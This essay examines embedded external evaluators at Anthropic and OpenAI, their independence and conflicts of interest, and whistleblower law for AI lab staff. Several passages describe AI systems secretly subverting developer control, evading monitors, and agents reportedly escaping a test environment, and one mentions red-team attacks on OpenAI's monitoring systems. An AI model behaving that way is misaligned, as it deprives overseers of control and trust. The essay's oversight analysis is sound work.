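On the day of the announcement, a group of evaluation organisations published an open letter that would rule out this kind of relationship. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) states that evaluators should have no other significant commercial business with the companies they evaluate. The letter had more than 100 signatories, including Rumman Chowdhury, whose team Twitter cut in 2022, and Daniel Kokotajlo, who had refused to sign OpenAI's exit agreement.

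Accenture could probably manage without Anthropic's fees, which makes it less dependent than a small evaluator would be. It also has enough staff to cover a large lab. Its conflict of interest comes more from its business of helping other companies use AI, because a damning verdict on Claude could upset clients who had bought Claude on Accenture's advice.

METR arrived at Anthropic on October 15. Anthropic gave six METR employees company equipment, office space and access similar to that of its own risk assessment teams, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). METR can publish its findings, and Anthropic can't veto them. Anthropic can require redactions only within categories of sensitive information agreed beforehand, but it decides what falls into those categories.

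METR had worked under much weaker terms just before this. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) discloses that Anthropic could have blocked its publication or redacted any part of it. Anthropic did neither, but an evaluator who knows that the company can veto a review may write more cautiously to avoid a veto.

When Anthropic announced METR's placement, it said that evaluators need expertise in testing frontier models and shouldn't own equity in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. The equity rule is stricter than any Anthropic applies to its own safety staff. Dependence is harder to rule out, because METR can fund itself without Anthropic but needs Anthropic's permission to assess its unreleased models.

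METR's six evaluators are also a small team for Anthropic, which has about 5,300 employees. Most of those employees have little to do with the riskiest research, so the team doesn't need to watch everyone. But it will have to choose what to examine, and Anthropic's researchers will know far better than the evaluators where to look.

### Four evaluators at OpenAI

On November 16, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo and METR test models for dangerous abilities and behaviour. Transluce, a nonprofit, builds tools for studying how AI systems behave. Goodfire, a company, works on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model as it produces an answer. According to the announcement, quoted by Mowshowitz, evaluators may get access to models saved partway through training, source code, training data and monitoring systems, and may hold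 discussions with researchers, depending on what each assessment needs.

Apollo Research is sending six people to OpenAI for four months to look for signs that models secretly work against their developers, or against the developers' control of later models. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes the access as "scoped", and its title presents the pilot as only a step towards embedded evaluations. If the four months began with the announcement, the pilot will end in mid-March 2027. OpenAI could then end Apollo's access by letting the agreement lapse, without having to expel its staff.

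OpenAI divides Apollo's work into four claims that Apollo will try to test:

- Training did not give models a reason to subvert control.
- Strong tests do not bring out subversion.
- Models have not attempted it during internal use.
- Monitoring would detect the reasoning behind it.

Apollo Research had proposed a similar design six weeks earlier in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), which suggests that evaluators should verify or falsify a developer's safety claims and report the results publicly. This gives evaluators some protection against adopting the lab's view, because everyone has agreed in advance what would count as failure. A single clear case of subversion during internal use would disprove the third claim, however friendly the evaluator had become with the engineers. The fourth claim is much harder to settle, because nobody can examine reasoning that the monitors missed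 and did not record. A lab that writes its own claims could also choose ones it expects to pass.

Apollo warns in its principles that embedded evaluations may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if labs give their findings little weight. Apollo won some protection against this at OpenAI. It will publish two reports, and it may explain publicly what it could not assess. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but it may not ask for redactions just because a finding is unfavourable.

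A rule about conversations with employees could matter more. Apollo can't publish information from these conversations unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it some other way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. The rule is reasonable in that employees sometimes repeat rumours or get things wrong. But it could also stop Apollo from publishing warnings that management disputes and no document proves, which are often the most useful information an insider can give an evaluator.

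Employees may not offer many such warnings anyway. Six weeks earlier, OpenAI had dismissed Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, who both said the company had objected to their outside contacts.

METR plans two assessments at OpenAI. The first will examine misaligned behaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run so far, including failures that OpenAI's own tests may have missed. METR can set its own priorities within that run. The second would test OpenAI's monitoring systems, but METR and OpenAI had reached only a preliminary agreement on it. In an earlier test, a METR employee and a Redwood Research employee spent three weeks attacking those systems and found several new weaknesses.

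Goodfire's staff will use its software to study the inside of OpenAI's models, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers monitor and debug training. Mowshowitz thought this looked a lot like contract work. Goodfire plans to publish some of its findings, but their main readers will be the people whose work it examines. OpenAI reportedly considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, but Goodfire declined because it thought it could do more good as a separate company.

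Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of evaluators but argued that the terms give them much less access than employees have. Former OpenAI safety researchers also found the conditions unacceptable. OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling its commitments under the White House accord, and did not mention Altman's pledge. In its defense, OpenAI called this a first phase, and no one had forced it to admit evaluators. Still, a senior OpenAI researcher who saw something odd in one training run could check whether it had appeared in earlier runs, while METR's agreed access in the first phase covers only one run.

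### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research is the best test so far of what an outsider can do with this kind of access. METR worked on the study from August 12 to October 29, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). Most of that period was before Anthropic announced METR's placement in its offices.

METR saw benchmark scores for Anthropic's unreleased models, looked at internal measurements from training, and questioned researchers about what the figures meant. Anthropic could refuse particular requests, but METR got more than it had expected. METR did not request or receive access to the unreleased models themselves. It had sole control of its methods and conclusions. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March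 2024 and October 2025.

Readers can't check much of the reasoning in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR discloses at the start that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic told METR that it wanted to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR was free to share its main conclusions, reveal that Anthropic had used its redaction rights and identify which findings depended on the redacted evidence. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

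Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic who oversees its safety policy, accepted that the redactions made it harder for others to check METR's work. He defended them by saying that the missing details had commercial value and might help rivals speed up their own research. That is a serious argument, particularly for a report on how quickly AI research is speeding up, because publishing the details could speed it up further. METR noted that the public had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

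Anthropic also benefits from the redactions, however good its reasons. An outside expert who suspects that METR was too kind or too harsh can't reconstruct the analysis to check. METR thought that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, which makes a second opinion more valuable. The AI Evaluator Forum's letter would allow redactions for only a limited time. A time limit would suit evidence about research methods, because a technique that could help a rival today may be common knowledge in two years. Another lab's evaluator could also read the full version under a confidentiality agreement and publish only whether they agreed with it.

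METR published findings that Anthropic had reason to dislike. In its public August report, Anthropic said that AI was making its research much faster but had not yet doubled its speed. In a private version, which METR also read, the company considered it plausible that the speed had more than doubled. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low. But it disagreed with the company on whether those models had crossed an early warning threshold, which METR thought plausible. The review came out on November 5, shortly before Anthropic went public.

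A captured evaluator would probably have expressed this disagreement more gently or waited a month to raise it. But the disagreement was mild, and McCandlish wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. The assessment did not require Anthropic to delay a model or stop a training run.

METR also disclosed in the assessment that one of its evaluators was in talks with Anthropic about a job, as *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) pointed out. One person among several could hardly have decided the result, but could have influenced which evidence the team pursued or how it read an ambiguous chart. Studies of rating analysts suggest that bias towards a future employer is the most worrying kind. A nuclear inspector in the same position would have had to step aside. METR could easily adopt the same rule, since job talks are usually short and someone else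 can take over the work.

### AEF-1 and its gaps

Bak-Coleman used the job talks to criticise AEF-1, a set of conditions for independent evaluation published by the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organisations. AEF-1 includes a checklist that evaluators fill in for each evaluation. Its first adopters included METR, Transluce and SecureBio, a biosecurity group that also evaluates Anthropic's models.

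Under AEF-1, the company that provides the AI system must not exercise "organizational or financial control" over the evaluator. Evaluators must clearly disclose any potential conflicts of interest relevant to the evaluation. The checklist covers specific conflicts, such as someone working on the evaluation who "simultaneously" works for the provider or one of its direct competitors.

That word creates the largest gap. METR correctly answered "No" for its Anthropic assessment because the evaluator had not started the new job. Someone who left the lab last month could also answer "No". Bak-Coleman gives the example of Tom Cunningham, who left OpenAI for METR and later worked on a METR report that covered OpenAI. That report's checklist does not mention his former job. Another researcher, Luke Hewitt, consulted for OpenAI on the risks of AI persuasion and later co-wrote a Transluce report that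 evaluated one of OpenAI's models.

Neither case shows that anybody softened a finding, and a former employee may be the person best able to spot what a lab is hiding. But scientific journals routinely ask about such ties. *PNAS* treats competing interests as relevant if they arose within the 48 months before submission. AEF-1's general duty to disclose could also cover recent jobs and pending offers, but it leaves the evaluator to decide what counts as a potential conflict, and a direct question about jobs and offers would be harder to overlook.

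Family and friends raise a similar problem. Bak-Coleman imagines a lab founder who gives his shares to his sister, leaves to start an evaluation organisation with money from their father's charity, and then evaluates her company. No specific question on the checklist would catch this, but the general duty surely would if the founder took it seriously, because almost anyone would regard a sister's fortune as a potential conflict. The example is better evidence that the checklist is incomplete than that AEF-1 would let such an evaluation pass as independent.

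The rule on control applies only to the company under evaluation, so a rival could in principle own the evaluator. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025, and Goodfire now works inside OpenAI. If Anthropic still owns the stake, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose it but would not rule out the work. Bak-Coleman notes that the public announcements don't show that Anthropic has any control over Goodfire. A rival's stake could also bias an evaluator towards being harsh, which a lab would notice sooner than the public would. American heart specialists have a stricter rule for the panels that write their treatment guidelines. A member with ties to the maker of a competing drug may join the discussion but may not vote on the affected recommendations.

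An evaluator can also have an indirect conflict of interest through its donors. The person behind a charity that funds an evaluator may own part of a lab, and Bak-Coleman objects that such stakes can stay undisclosed under AEF-1. He expects defenders to reply that some of these donors have moved their shares into charitable vehicles, as Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna did with their stake in Anthropic. He answers that the problem is the structure, whatever any one donor intends, and asks how people would react if oil companies' investors funded the groups that inspected the oil companies. As an easy first step, an evaluator could publish a list of its large donors and ask each of them to declare any stake in the labs it evaluates.

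A disclosure form can do least about the objection that evaluators fear losing future access. Any evaluator who hopes to return to any lab next year has a reason to be agreeable now. The Forum's open letter addresses this at least partly by calling for protection against retaliation by the lab and for funding that continues even after an unflattering report. But a lab can quietly decline to renew an agreement without admitting that it is retaliating.

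People involved in the Forum had sent Bak-Coleman AEF-1 in response to his earlier critical post. METR also has its own test for conflicts, which is better than a checklist in some ways. METR asks whether a reasonable outsider would have materially less trust in an assessment after reading the full details of every possible conflict. But METR staff answer that question themselves, and an outside reviewer might well have reached a different answer about the job talks.

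### How independent is METR?

Gyges, who writes a newsletter on AI, argued in mid-September that METR could not be a meaningful check on Anthropic. Much of the argument relies on METR's own disclosures that some of its staff have "strong social ties to employees of AI companies" and that it works out of Constellation, a shared research centre that also hosts some lab staff. Gyges thinks METR would probably have to withdraw from evaluating Anthropic if it had to meet the independence rules for accountants.

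Social ties are a reasonable concern, since friendship can influence an outside evaluator as easily as an employee. METR also has ties to other evaluators. One of its board members was previously a founding adviser to Transluce, so these two groups, out of the four that OpenAI admitted, are less separate than they look.

Gyges made several objections about money. METR refuses cash from AI labs but accepts free use of their models, which would otherwise cost it a great deal. METR also received $10 million through a programme at the RAND Corporation, a research institute, which got the money from Coefficient Giving. Coefficient Giving's main funders are investors in Anthropic. Its former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, now works at Anthropic and is married to the company's president, Daniela Amodei. Gyges suspected that everyone had expected the $10 million to end up at METR, but admitted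 this was impossible to prove.

These links would matter more if METR had no other sources of funding. METR reported in August 2026 that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months. If the RAND money was part of that total, it made up about 14%, and an organisation can survive losing that share of its income. Free model use is harder to replace, because only the lab itself can provide its unreleased models.

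METR is also small. It told reporters that it had about 35 employees, and Gyges doubted that many of them evaluated models. Putting six people in Anthropic's offices takes about a sixth of the staff, and working inside OpenAI would take more. Hiring would help, but METR would be competing with the labs for the same people while paying nonprofit salaries.

Gyges' last objection was that METR has no power over Anthropic and can stay only as long as Anthropic wants it there. Gyges considered this the least important point, but it is arguably the strongest, because it would apply equally to an evaluator with no friends in the industry and an unlimited budget. Amodei's comparison with bank supervision is accurate about where the evaluators work and what they can read, but not about what happens if they object, because a bank can't ask its examiner to leave.

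METR's work since then is some evidence against the harsher parts of this criticism. METR disagreed with Anthropic in public, reported its own evaluator's job talks and exposed gaps in OpenAI's monitoring. Gyges proposed that METR hire an accounting firm to review its conflicts of interest and publish the result. The review would cost little compared with $71 million and would give readers better evidence than METR's assurances or its critics' suspicions.

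### Who should pay for outside evaluators

Labs now pay for some of this work. According to Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), Apollo generally asks the organisations it evaluates to pay a fair market rate. It refuses any payment that depends on the result, takes no other grants or investments from those organisations, and doesn't let staff work on evaluations of labs in which they have a financial interest. These rules guard against outright bribery, but an evaluator may still hope for another contract from the same lab.

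Evaluators funded by donors don't need a contract with a lab, but they still need access to it because access helps them raise money. Suppose an evaluation group spends $20 million a year, of which one lab pays $8 million and donors give $12 million. If the group lost access to that lab, donors would give $5 million less, because they are paying for an inside view. Losing the lab would therefore cost the group $13 million in total. If a harsh report raises the chance of that by 25 percentage points, the group's expected loss is $3.25 million. The table compares this with other arrangements that give the group the same budget.

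| Source of the $8 million | Can the lab end access? | Expected loss from a harsh report |
|---|---|---|
| The lab | Yes | $3.25 million |
| Donors with no stake in the lab | Yes | $1.25 million |
| A levy on all labs | Yes | $1.25 million |
| A levy on all labs | No | $0 |

The figures are invented, but they suggest that changing who funds the group solves only part of the problem. Even a well-funded group has something to lose by annoying the lab, as long as the lab can end the arrangement. If the donors own shares in the lab, the group might also lose some of their support after a harsh report.

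A levy wouldn't have to be large. Six evaluators at each of five labs, at $500,000 each in salaries and overheads, would cost $15 million a year, or $3 million per lab. Anthropic alone expects to invest an average of at least $200 million a year in evaluation capacity through its partnership with Accenture. Deciding who hands out the money would be harder. If the labs ran the pool together, they could agree to withhold money from an evaluator they all disliked. An independent board could choose evaluators and assign them to labs, which would also stop each lab from picking the friendliest one.

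Government funding can bring political pressure. The US government's own testing centre gets only $10 million a year, one-twentieth of Anthropic's planned yearly average, and its staff have reason to worry about whether their findings will please the White House. Private evaluators on government contracts might face the same pressure. Anthropic aims to propose by December 15, 2026 ways for governments to fund embedded evaluators, secure their access and keep them independent.

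The law could help most with access. According to Charnock and colleagues, an Illinois law, SB 315, requires large frontier developers to hire a third party every year to independently audit whether they comply with it. An annual audit is narrower than a permanent presence at the lab, and the developer still hires its own auditor. An auditor who wants to be rehired the next year is in much the same position as Apollo or METR, except that the lab must replace any auditor it drops.

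Charnock and colleagues recommend continuous assessments, with detailed public reports at least every quarter. Evaluators would get any information they asked for unless the lab gave a specific reason to refuse, and would control their reports' conclusions. They would take serious or unresolved concerns to the board or another oversight body, such as Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, and eventually to government. A lab that accepted these terms voluntarily could withdraw from them after a bad report.

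A contract could discourage a lab from ending an evaluator's access early, without new legislation. The lab might agree to admit the evaluator for at least two years, pay the full fee into an outside account at the start, and let the evaluator publish a final report if the lab ended the agreement early. The contract would need an exception for security breaches, and someone other than the lab would have to decide whether a breach had occurred. A four-month pilot gives evaluators barely enough time to learn whom to ask, and they would spend much of it wondering whether the lab will invite them back. Labs might still object that two years is a long time to keep a poor evaluator.

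## Legal and contractual protection against retaliation

An employee who upsets an AI lab may lose a job, a promotion or next year's shares, while an outside evaluator may lose access to the lab. US law has traditionally offered employees little help unless they reported something illegal, and much of what worries AI safety staff is legal. AI employees complained publicly about this gap for more than a year before a California law, SB 53, partly closed it in September 2025.

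### The "Right to Warn" letter and the 2024 complaint

In June 2024, a few weeks after OpenAI's exit agreements became public, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They called ordinary whistleblower protections "insufficient because they focus on illegal activity", in a passage quoted by LawAI, a legal research group. They asked AI companies to accept four principles:

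- Companies would not forbid criticism about risks, or punish it by taking away vested pay.
- Current and former staff would have a verifiably anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation.
- Staff could also raise concerns in public, as long as they protected trade secrets.
- Companies would not retaliate against people who published confidential information about risks after other channels had failed.

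The last principle was the most demanding for companies, but the signatories accepted that once a good anonymous channel existed, staff should use it first.

In July 2024, the Washington Post reported that whistleblowers had complained to the SEC, the US securities regulator, about OpenAI's agreements with its staff. They said the agreements required staff to get the company's permission before giving confidential information to federal authorities, and to give up any reward for that information. The SEC rewards informants with 10% to 30% of sanctions above $1 million, according to Whistleblower Network News.

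An SEC rule forbids companies to obstruct reports of possible securities violations, so it helps someone who thinks a lab has misled investors but not someone who thinks its model is dangerous. A company can break the rule just by imposing a silencing agreement, even if it never enforces the agreement. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) notes that one such case ended in an $18 million penalty. OpenAI has said that its policy protected employees' right to make protected disclosures, and the SEC does not appear to have announced any action against the company.

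### What SB 53 protects

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), which took effect in January 2026, bars companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 calculations from retaliating against a "covered employee". This means an employee "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". These incidents include a loss of control that injures someone, and a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring in a way that makes a catastrophe more likely.

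A covered employee may report that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a "catastrophic risk". A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or destroy more than $1 billion of property. The incident must also involve a model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control.

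The employee may also report that the company has broken SB 53 itself. This may be more useful, because developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework and comply with it. If a large lab breaks its framework, it is breaking the law, so the employee doesn't have to argue about how many people might die.

The law protects employees who have "reasonable cause to believe" that a danger exists, even if they are wrong. San Francisco Public Press was too narrow in saying that it protects staff only if harm has already happened or they have predicted a catastrophe. Another clause only prevents a fall in share value from counting towards the $1 billion of damage, but the article treated it as a limit on what whistleblowers can recover in court.

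This section protects a covered employee who reports a concern to California's attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or another covered employee with the power to investigate or correct the problem. It does not protect reports to journalists or to outside evaluators such as METR, even if the evaluator's staff work in the same building as the employee.

Large developers must also provide an internal channel for anonymous reports. The company must update the person who made the report every month, and share reports and responses at least once a quarter with its officers and directors, except any whom the report accuses. This gives directors a source of bad news that leadership does not filter. But LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* warns that companies can probably work out who wrote a report, especially if few people are allowed to use the channel, and that the law does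 not explicitly forbid them to try.

An employee who sues must show that their report probably contributed to the company's action against them. The company must then prove, by "clear and convincing evidence", that it would have taken the same action for legitimate, independent reasons. A judge can order temporary relief while the case continues and must consider whether the company's conduct would discourage other staff from speaking up. Employees who win can also recover their legal fees.

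### Who is left out

Early drafts of the bill covered contractors, board members and all employees. Senator Scott Wiener, the bill's author, narrowed the definition of who was covered in the first week of September 2025, and his office would not tell San Francisco Public Press who had asked for the change. Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, which co-sponsored the bill, defended the compromise, arguing that if too many people had these protections, more of them would use them unfairly, and that labs had a real interest in protecting trade secrets.

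That argument better supports restricting where people can report than who can report. A contractor who tells the attorney general about a dangerous model reveals no more than an employee would. SB 53 also exempts covered employees' reports from public records requests.

Employees in other roles still have some protection under California's general whistleblower law, which covers any employee who reports a legal violation, including a violation of SB 53. An engineer outside the safety unit would therefore be protected for reporting a broken safety promise, but not for reporting a catastrophic danger that broke no law. According to LawAI, the general law excludes contractors too, although labs often use them to attack models to find flaws. The general law does forbid employers to punish an employee for being a whistleblower's relative. LawAI notes that SB 53's protections do not cover relatives,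 which matters in the San Francisco area because couples often both work in AI.

The high threshold excludes many serious concerns. Sayidali and colleagues describe a senior safety executive whom OpenAI dismissed in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a risky product launch and raising child-safety concerns. OpenAI said the dismissal was unrelated to her objections and accused her of discriminating against a male employee, which she denies. Even if her account is right, child-safety concerns would rarely meet SB 53's definition of a catastrophic risk. To be protected, she would probably have needed to identify a law or a promise in its framework that OpenAI had broken.

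### The law's first year

No employee appears to have won a case under SB 53's whistleblower section, or even publicly brought one. It is hard to tell from this how many have used the section, because internal reports are secret. Starting January 1, 2027, the attorney general must publish anonymised yearly summaries of the reports the office has reviewed.

In the closest public case, former xAI engineer Devin Kim sued the company and its owner, SpaceX, in June 2026, according to Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026). He says that an xAI co-founder dismissed him in September 2025, just before he was due to present to company leaders on AI safety. Neither company immediately commented.

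Since SB 53 was not yet in force, Kim is relying on other California law. He alleges in his lawsuit that he warned that neglecting safety "virtually guaranteed" that xAI would commit unlawful acts, from discrimination to spreading weapons of mass destruction. Under SB 53, an employee with the same fears today could report the danger without linking it to unlawful acts, if the job was covered and the danger was large enough.

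In November 2026, California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. The Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that in the weeks before the attack, OpenAI ignored or missed signs that its AI agents had escaped their test environment. The case is about safeguards, not retaliation, but a safety employee who had seen those signs might have been able to alert the state.

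### A skipped test and a poor review

Suppose a reviewer at a large Californian lab discovers that a team launched a model without testing whether it could help with biological weapons. The reviewer emails the head of safety. Six months later, after three years of good reviews, the reviewer's manager gives them a poor one. The lab cuts that year's share grant from $500,000 to $300,000 and denies them a promotion worth $60,000 a year. Over three years, the smaller grant and lost promotion cost the reviewer $380,000.

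In court, the reviewer could easily show that they were a covered employee and that the head of safety was a proper person to report to. Whether the law protected the report would depend on where the lab had promised to run the test. If the promise was in the published framework, skipping the test was probably a violation. If it was only in an internal plan, the reviewer would need reasonable grounds to believe that skipping the test created a catastrophic danger, which would be harder to show if other tests had found nothing.

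The lab might argue that reporting violations was simply part of the reviewer's job. California's general law explicitly protects reports made as part of an employee's duties, but SB 53's section lacks that language, so the reviewer would be wise to sue under both laws.

SB 53 does not define retaliation. In a 2005 case against L'Oréal, California's Supreme Court held that retaliation must materially affect someone's employment, but that courts can consider a series of smaller acts together. The lost promotion would very likely count. The poor review might not count by itself, but it would help explain the other two losses.

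The reviewer would find it hardest to show that the report contributed to these decisions. They would need evidence such as messages between managers, or better treatment of colleagues with similar records. They would also have to show that the decision-makers knew about the report. An anonymous report makes retaliation less likely, but if the manager guesses who sent it, the reviewer may find it very hard to prove that the manager knew.

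The lab's best defence would be a document written before the report, such as a promotion committee's note that the reviewer was not ready. A list of missed deadlines that the manager started keeping the week after the report would be much less convincing. The lab could also win on only some points. For example, a company-wide cut could explain the smaller share grant but not the poor review.

If the reviewer had a 30% chance of recovering the full $380,000, the lawsuit would be worth $114,000 on average, leaving $266,000 of the loss uncovered. It might also take years and make other labs wary of hiring them. The state can fine an employer up to $10,000 for retaliation, according to LawAI, a trivial amount for a company with more than $500 million in revenue. Retaliation is hardest to challenge when it is subtle, as with the raises and furlough rankings of Boeing's certification engineers.

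### Europe and the proposed federal law

This reviewer would have a stronger case under the European Union's 2019 whistleblower directive, which lists poor performance reviews and withheld promotions as retaliation. A worker only has to show that they made a protected report and then suffered a detriment. The employer must then prove that it acted for other, justified reasons. The directive also covers contractors, job applicants and whistleblowers' relatives, and it sometimes protects people who go public, for example when the authorities have failed to act or the danger is imminent.

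Since August 2026, the EU's AI Act has applied these protections to workers who report breaches of the Act. The European Commission's AI Office opened an online channel for such reports in November 2025. To be protected, a worker must report a breach of EU law, not just a danger. But the Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks, so skipping a test could be a breach.

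The main weakness of European protection is its geographical reach. Anyone can send the AI Office a tip, but an employee in San Francisco would have trouble using European law to challenge a retaliatory performance review. Google DeepMind's London staff come under British law, which since 1998 has protected workers who report dangers to health or safety, however few people are at risk.

US Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. It would protect workers who report any "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security. Workers would first complain to the Labor Department and could take the case to a jury in federal court after 180 days, according to the National Whistleblower Center's *Pass the AI Whistleblower Protection Act*.

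In June 2026, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed almost the same protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill. Neither version had become law by early December, and the original bill will lapse unless Congress passes it before the current session ends in January 2027.

| | California's SB 53 | EU directive | Proposed US law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contractors | Not covered | Covered | Covered in the defence bill version |
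| Danger that breaks no law | Catastrophic risks only | Not covered | Any substantial and specific danger |
| Going public | Not expressly protected | Sometimes protected | Not expressly protected |
| Proving the link | Employee first, then employer | Employer must disprove it | Employee first, then employer |

Sayidali and colleagues consider the federal proposal the strongest so far in the US but see three gaps. It would stop a company from enforcing a confidentiality agreement against a whistleblower, but it would not punish the company for writing an unlawful one. They cite a March 2026 report by congressional auditors, which found that such agreements deter whistleblowing even when they are unenforceable, because employees don't know they are. The proposal also leaves out unpaid outside testers, and it does not say clearly whether cancelling someone's equity counts as retaliation. Gitau,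 Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, add that the proposal may not protect employees who report violations of state AI laws such as SB 53.

### What the labs promise

In October 2024, OpenAI published its policy on raising concerns. Staff can go to a manager, the legal or human resources teams, or an anonymous hotline. The policy forbids retaliation and states that employees remain free to report to government agencies. OpenAI had already dropped non-disparagement clauses from its standard exit papers.

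Anthropic made more specific promises in its Responsible Scaling Policy that same month. Staff could anonymously tell the executive in charge of the policy that the company was not following it, and complaints about that executive could go to the board. Anthropic also said that no non-disparagement clause would prevent people from raising safety concerns or from revealing that the clause existed. Some of its earlier exit agreements had been ambiguous about this, so Sam McCandlish, one of its founders, wrote in July 2024 that the company would not enforce them against anyone with safety concerns.

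Google's code of conduct forbids retaliation against workers who report possible violations of the code, company policy or the law. Google DeepMind does not appear to have published a separate policy on reporting AI risks or a promise about non-disparagement clauses.

Anthropic's promise on non-disparagement is the clearest of these, but a company can usually rewrite its own policy. Promises in a large lab's SB 53 framework are harder to ignore, because breaking one can bring a penalty of up to $1 million. The lab can still change the framework, but it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. A lab that wants to protect its reviewers could put its ban on retaliation in its framework.

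### Confidentiality and the power to stop a release

Safety staff know things that could help a rival or a criminal, so some duty of confidentiality is reasonable. US law lets people disclose trade secrets to officials in confidence to report a suspected violation of law. A report about a danger that breaks no law may fall outside that exception. SB 53 forbids contracts that prevent covered employees from making such reports, but an employee without a lawyer may not want to risk their savings on how the two laws interact.

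These laws also do not protect every disclosure by someone who has made a report. OpenAI said the three safety employees it dismissed in October 2026 had mishandled sensitive information. An employer with good evidence of such a breach could meet SB 53's burden of proof even if the employee had also made a protected report.

Courts can protect the job of a reviewer who reports a danger, but the report may still not stop the lab from releasing the model. LawAI points out that the attorney general has no clear mandate to intervene in a dangerous activity that breaks no law, and that the state office that receives incident reports has no clear power to make a company change its plans.

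The attorney general can sue a lab that breaks its framework, but breaking it may still save the lab money. If running a test the framework requires would delay a launch by a month and cost $20 million, a lab could save $19 million by skipping the test and paying the maximum fine of $1 million. However, bad publicity might cost the lab more than the fine.

### Better terms in the employment contract

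A lab can give its reviewers more protection than the law requires. The reviewer in the opening example had $2 million of unvested equity and a 10% chance of dismissal for blocking a release, so the expected loss was $200,000. The table shows how different contract terms would change that figure.

| Contract term | Expected loss from dismissal |
|---|---|
| No protection | $200,000 |
| Board consent, if it halves the risk of dismissal | $100,000 |
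| $1 million in severance | $100,000 |
| Continued vesting after dismissal | $0 |

Banks already use the first of these protections. International guidelines for bank supervision say that a bank's board should approve the removal of its chief risk officer, and that the bank should generally announce the removal publicly. Board consent helps only if directors are willing to overrule leadership, and OpenAI's directors may have become less willing after Sam Altman was fired and reinstated in November 2023. The board should also hear from the reviewer directly, or it will have only the managers' version of events.

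Severance is simple, and the lab can set the amount in advance. Continued vesting protects the reviewer better but leaves them with a stake in the lab's share price. Combining the two could overcompensate a reviewer who quickly found another job, and might tempt someone to provoke a dismissal.

None of these terms would help a reviewer who keeps their job but loses a promotion. Executives often negotiate a "good reason" clause, which lets them resign and still collect severance if the company demotes them or cuts their pay. A lab could offer reviewers the same right and extend it to unexplained drops in their share grants. Reviewers would still have to leave to use it, so the lab could lose a reviewer whose concerns may have been valid.

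Data protection officers check how their own employers handle personal information, and EU law forbids those employers to dismiss or penalise them for doing that job. Germany generally lets employers dismiss them only for a serious cause. A lab could write a similar rule into its reviewers' contracts, so that a punitive pay cut would breach the contract even if the reviewer had not reported a catastrophe.

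These promises would cost a large lab little. If it employed 50 reviewers, each with $2 million of unvested equity, and dismissed one a year, continued vesting would cost at most about $2 million a year. The lab would sometimes have to pay that money to a reviewer who was bad at the job. But if it could avoid paying by alleging poor performance, the clause would protect reviewers very little. An exception for serious misconduct is more workable, again with an independent arbitrator deciding, and the reviewer should be free to publish the ruling with any trade secrets removed.
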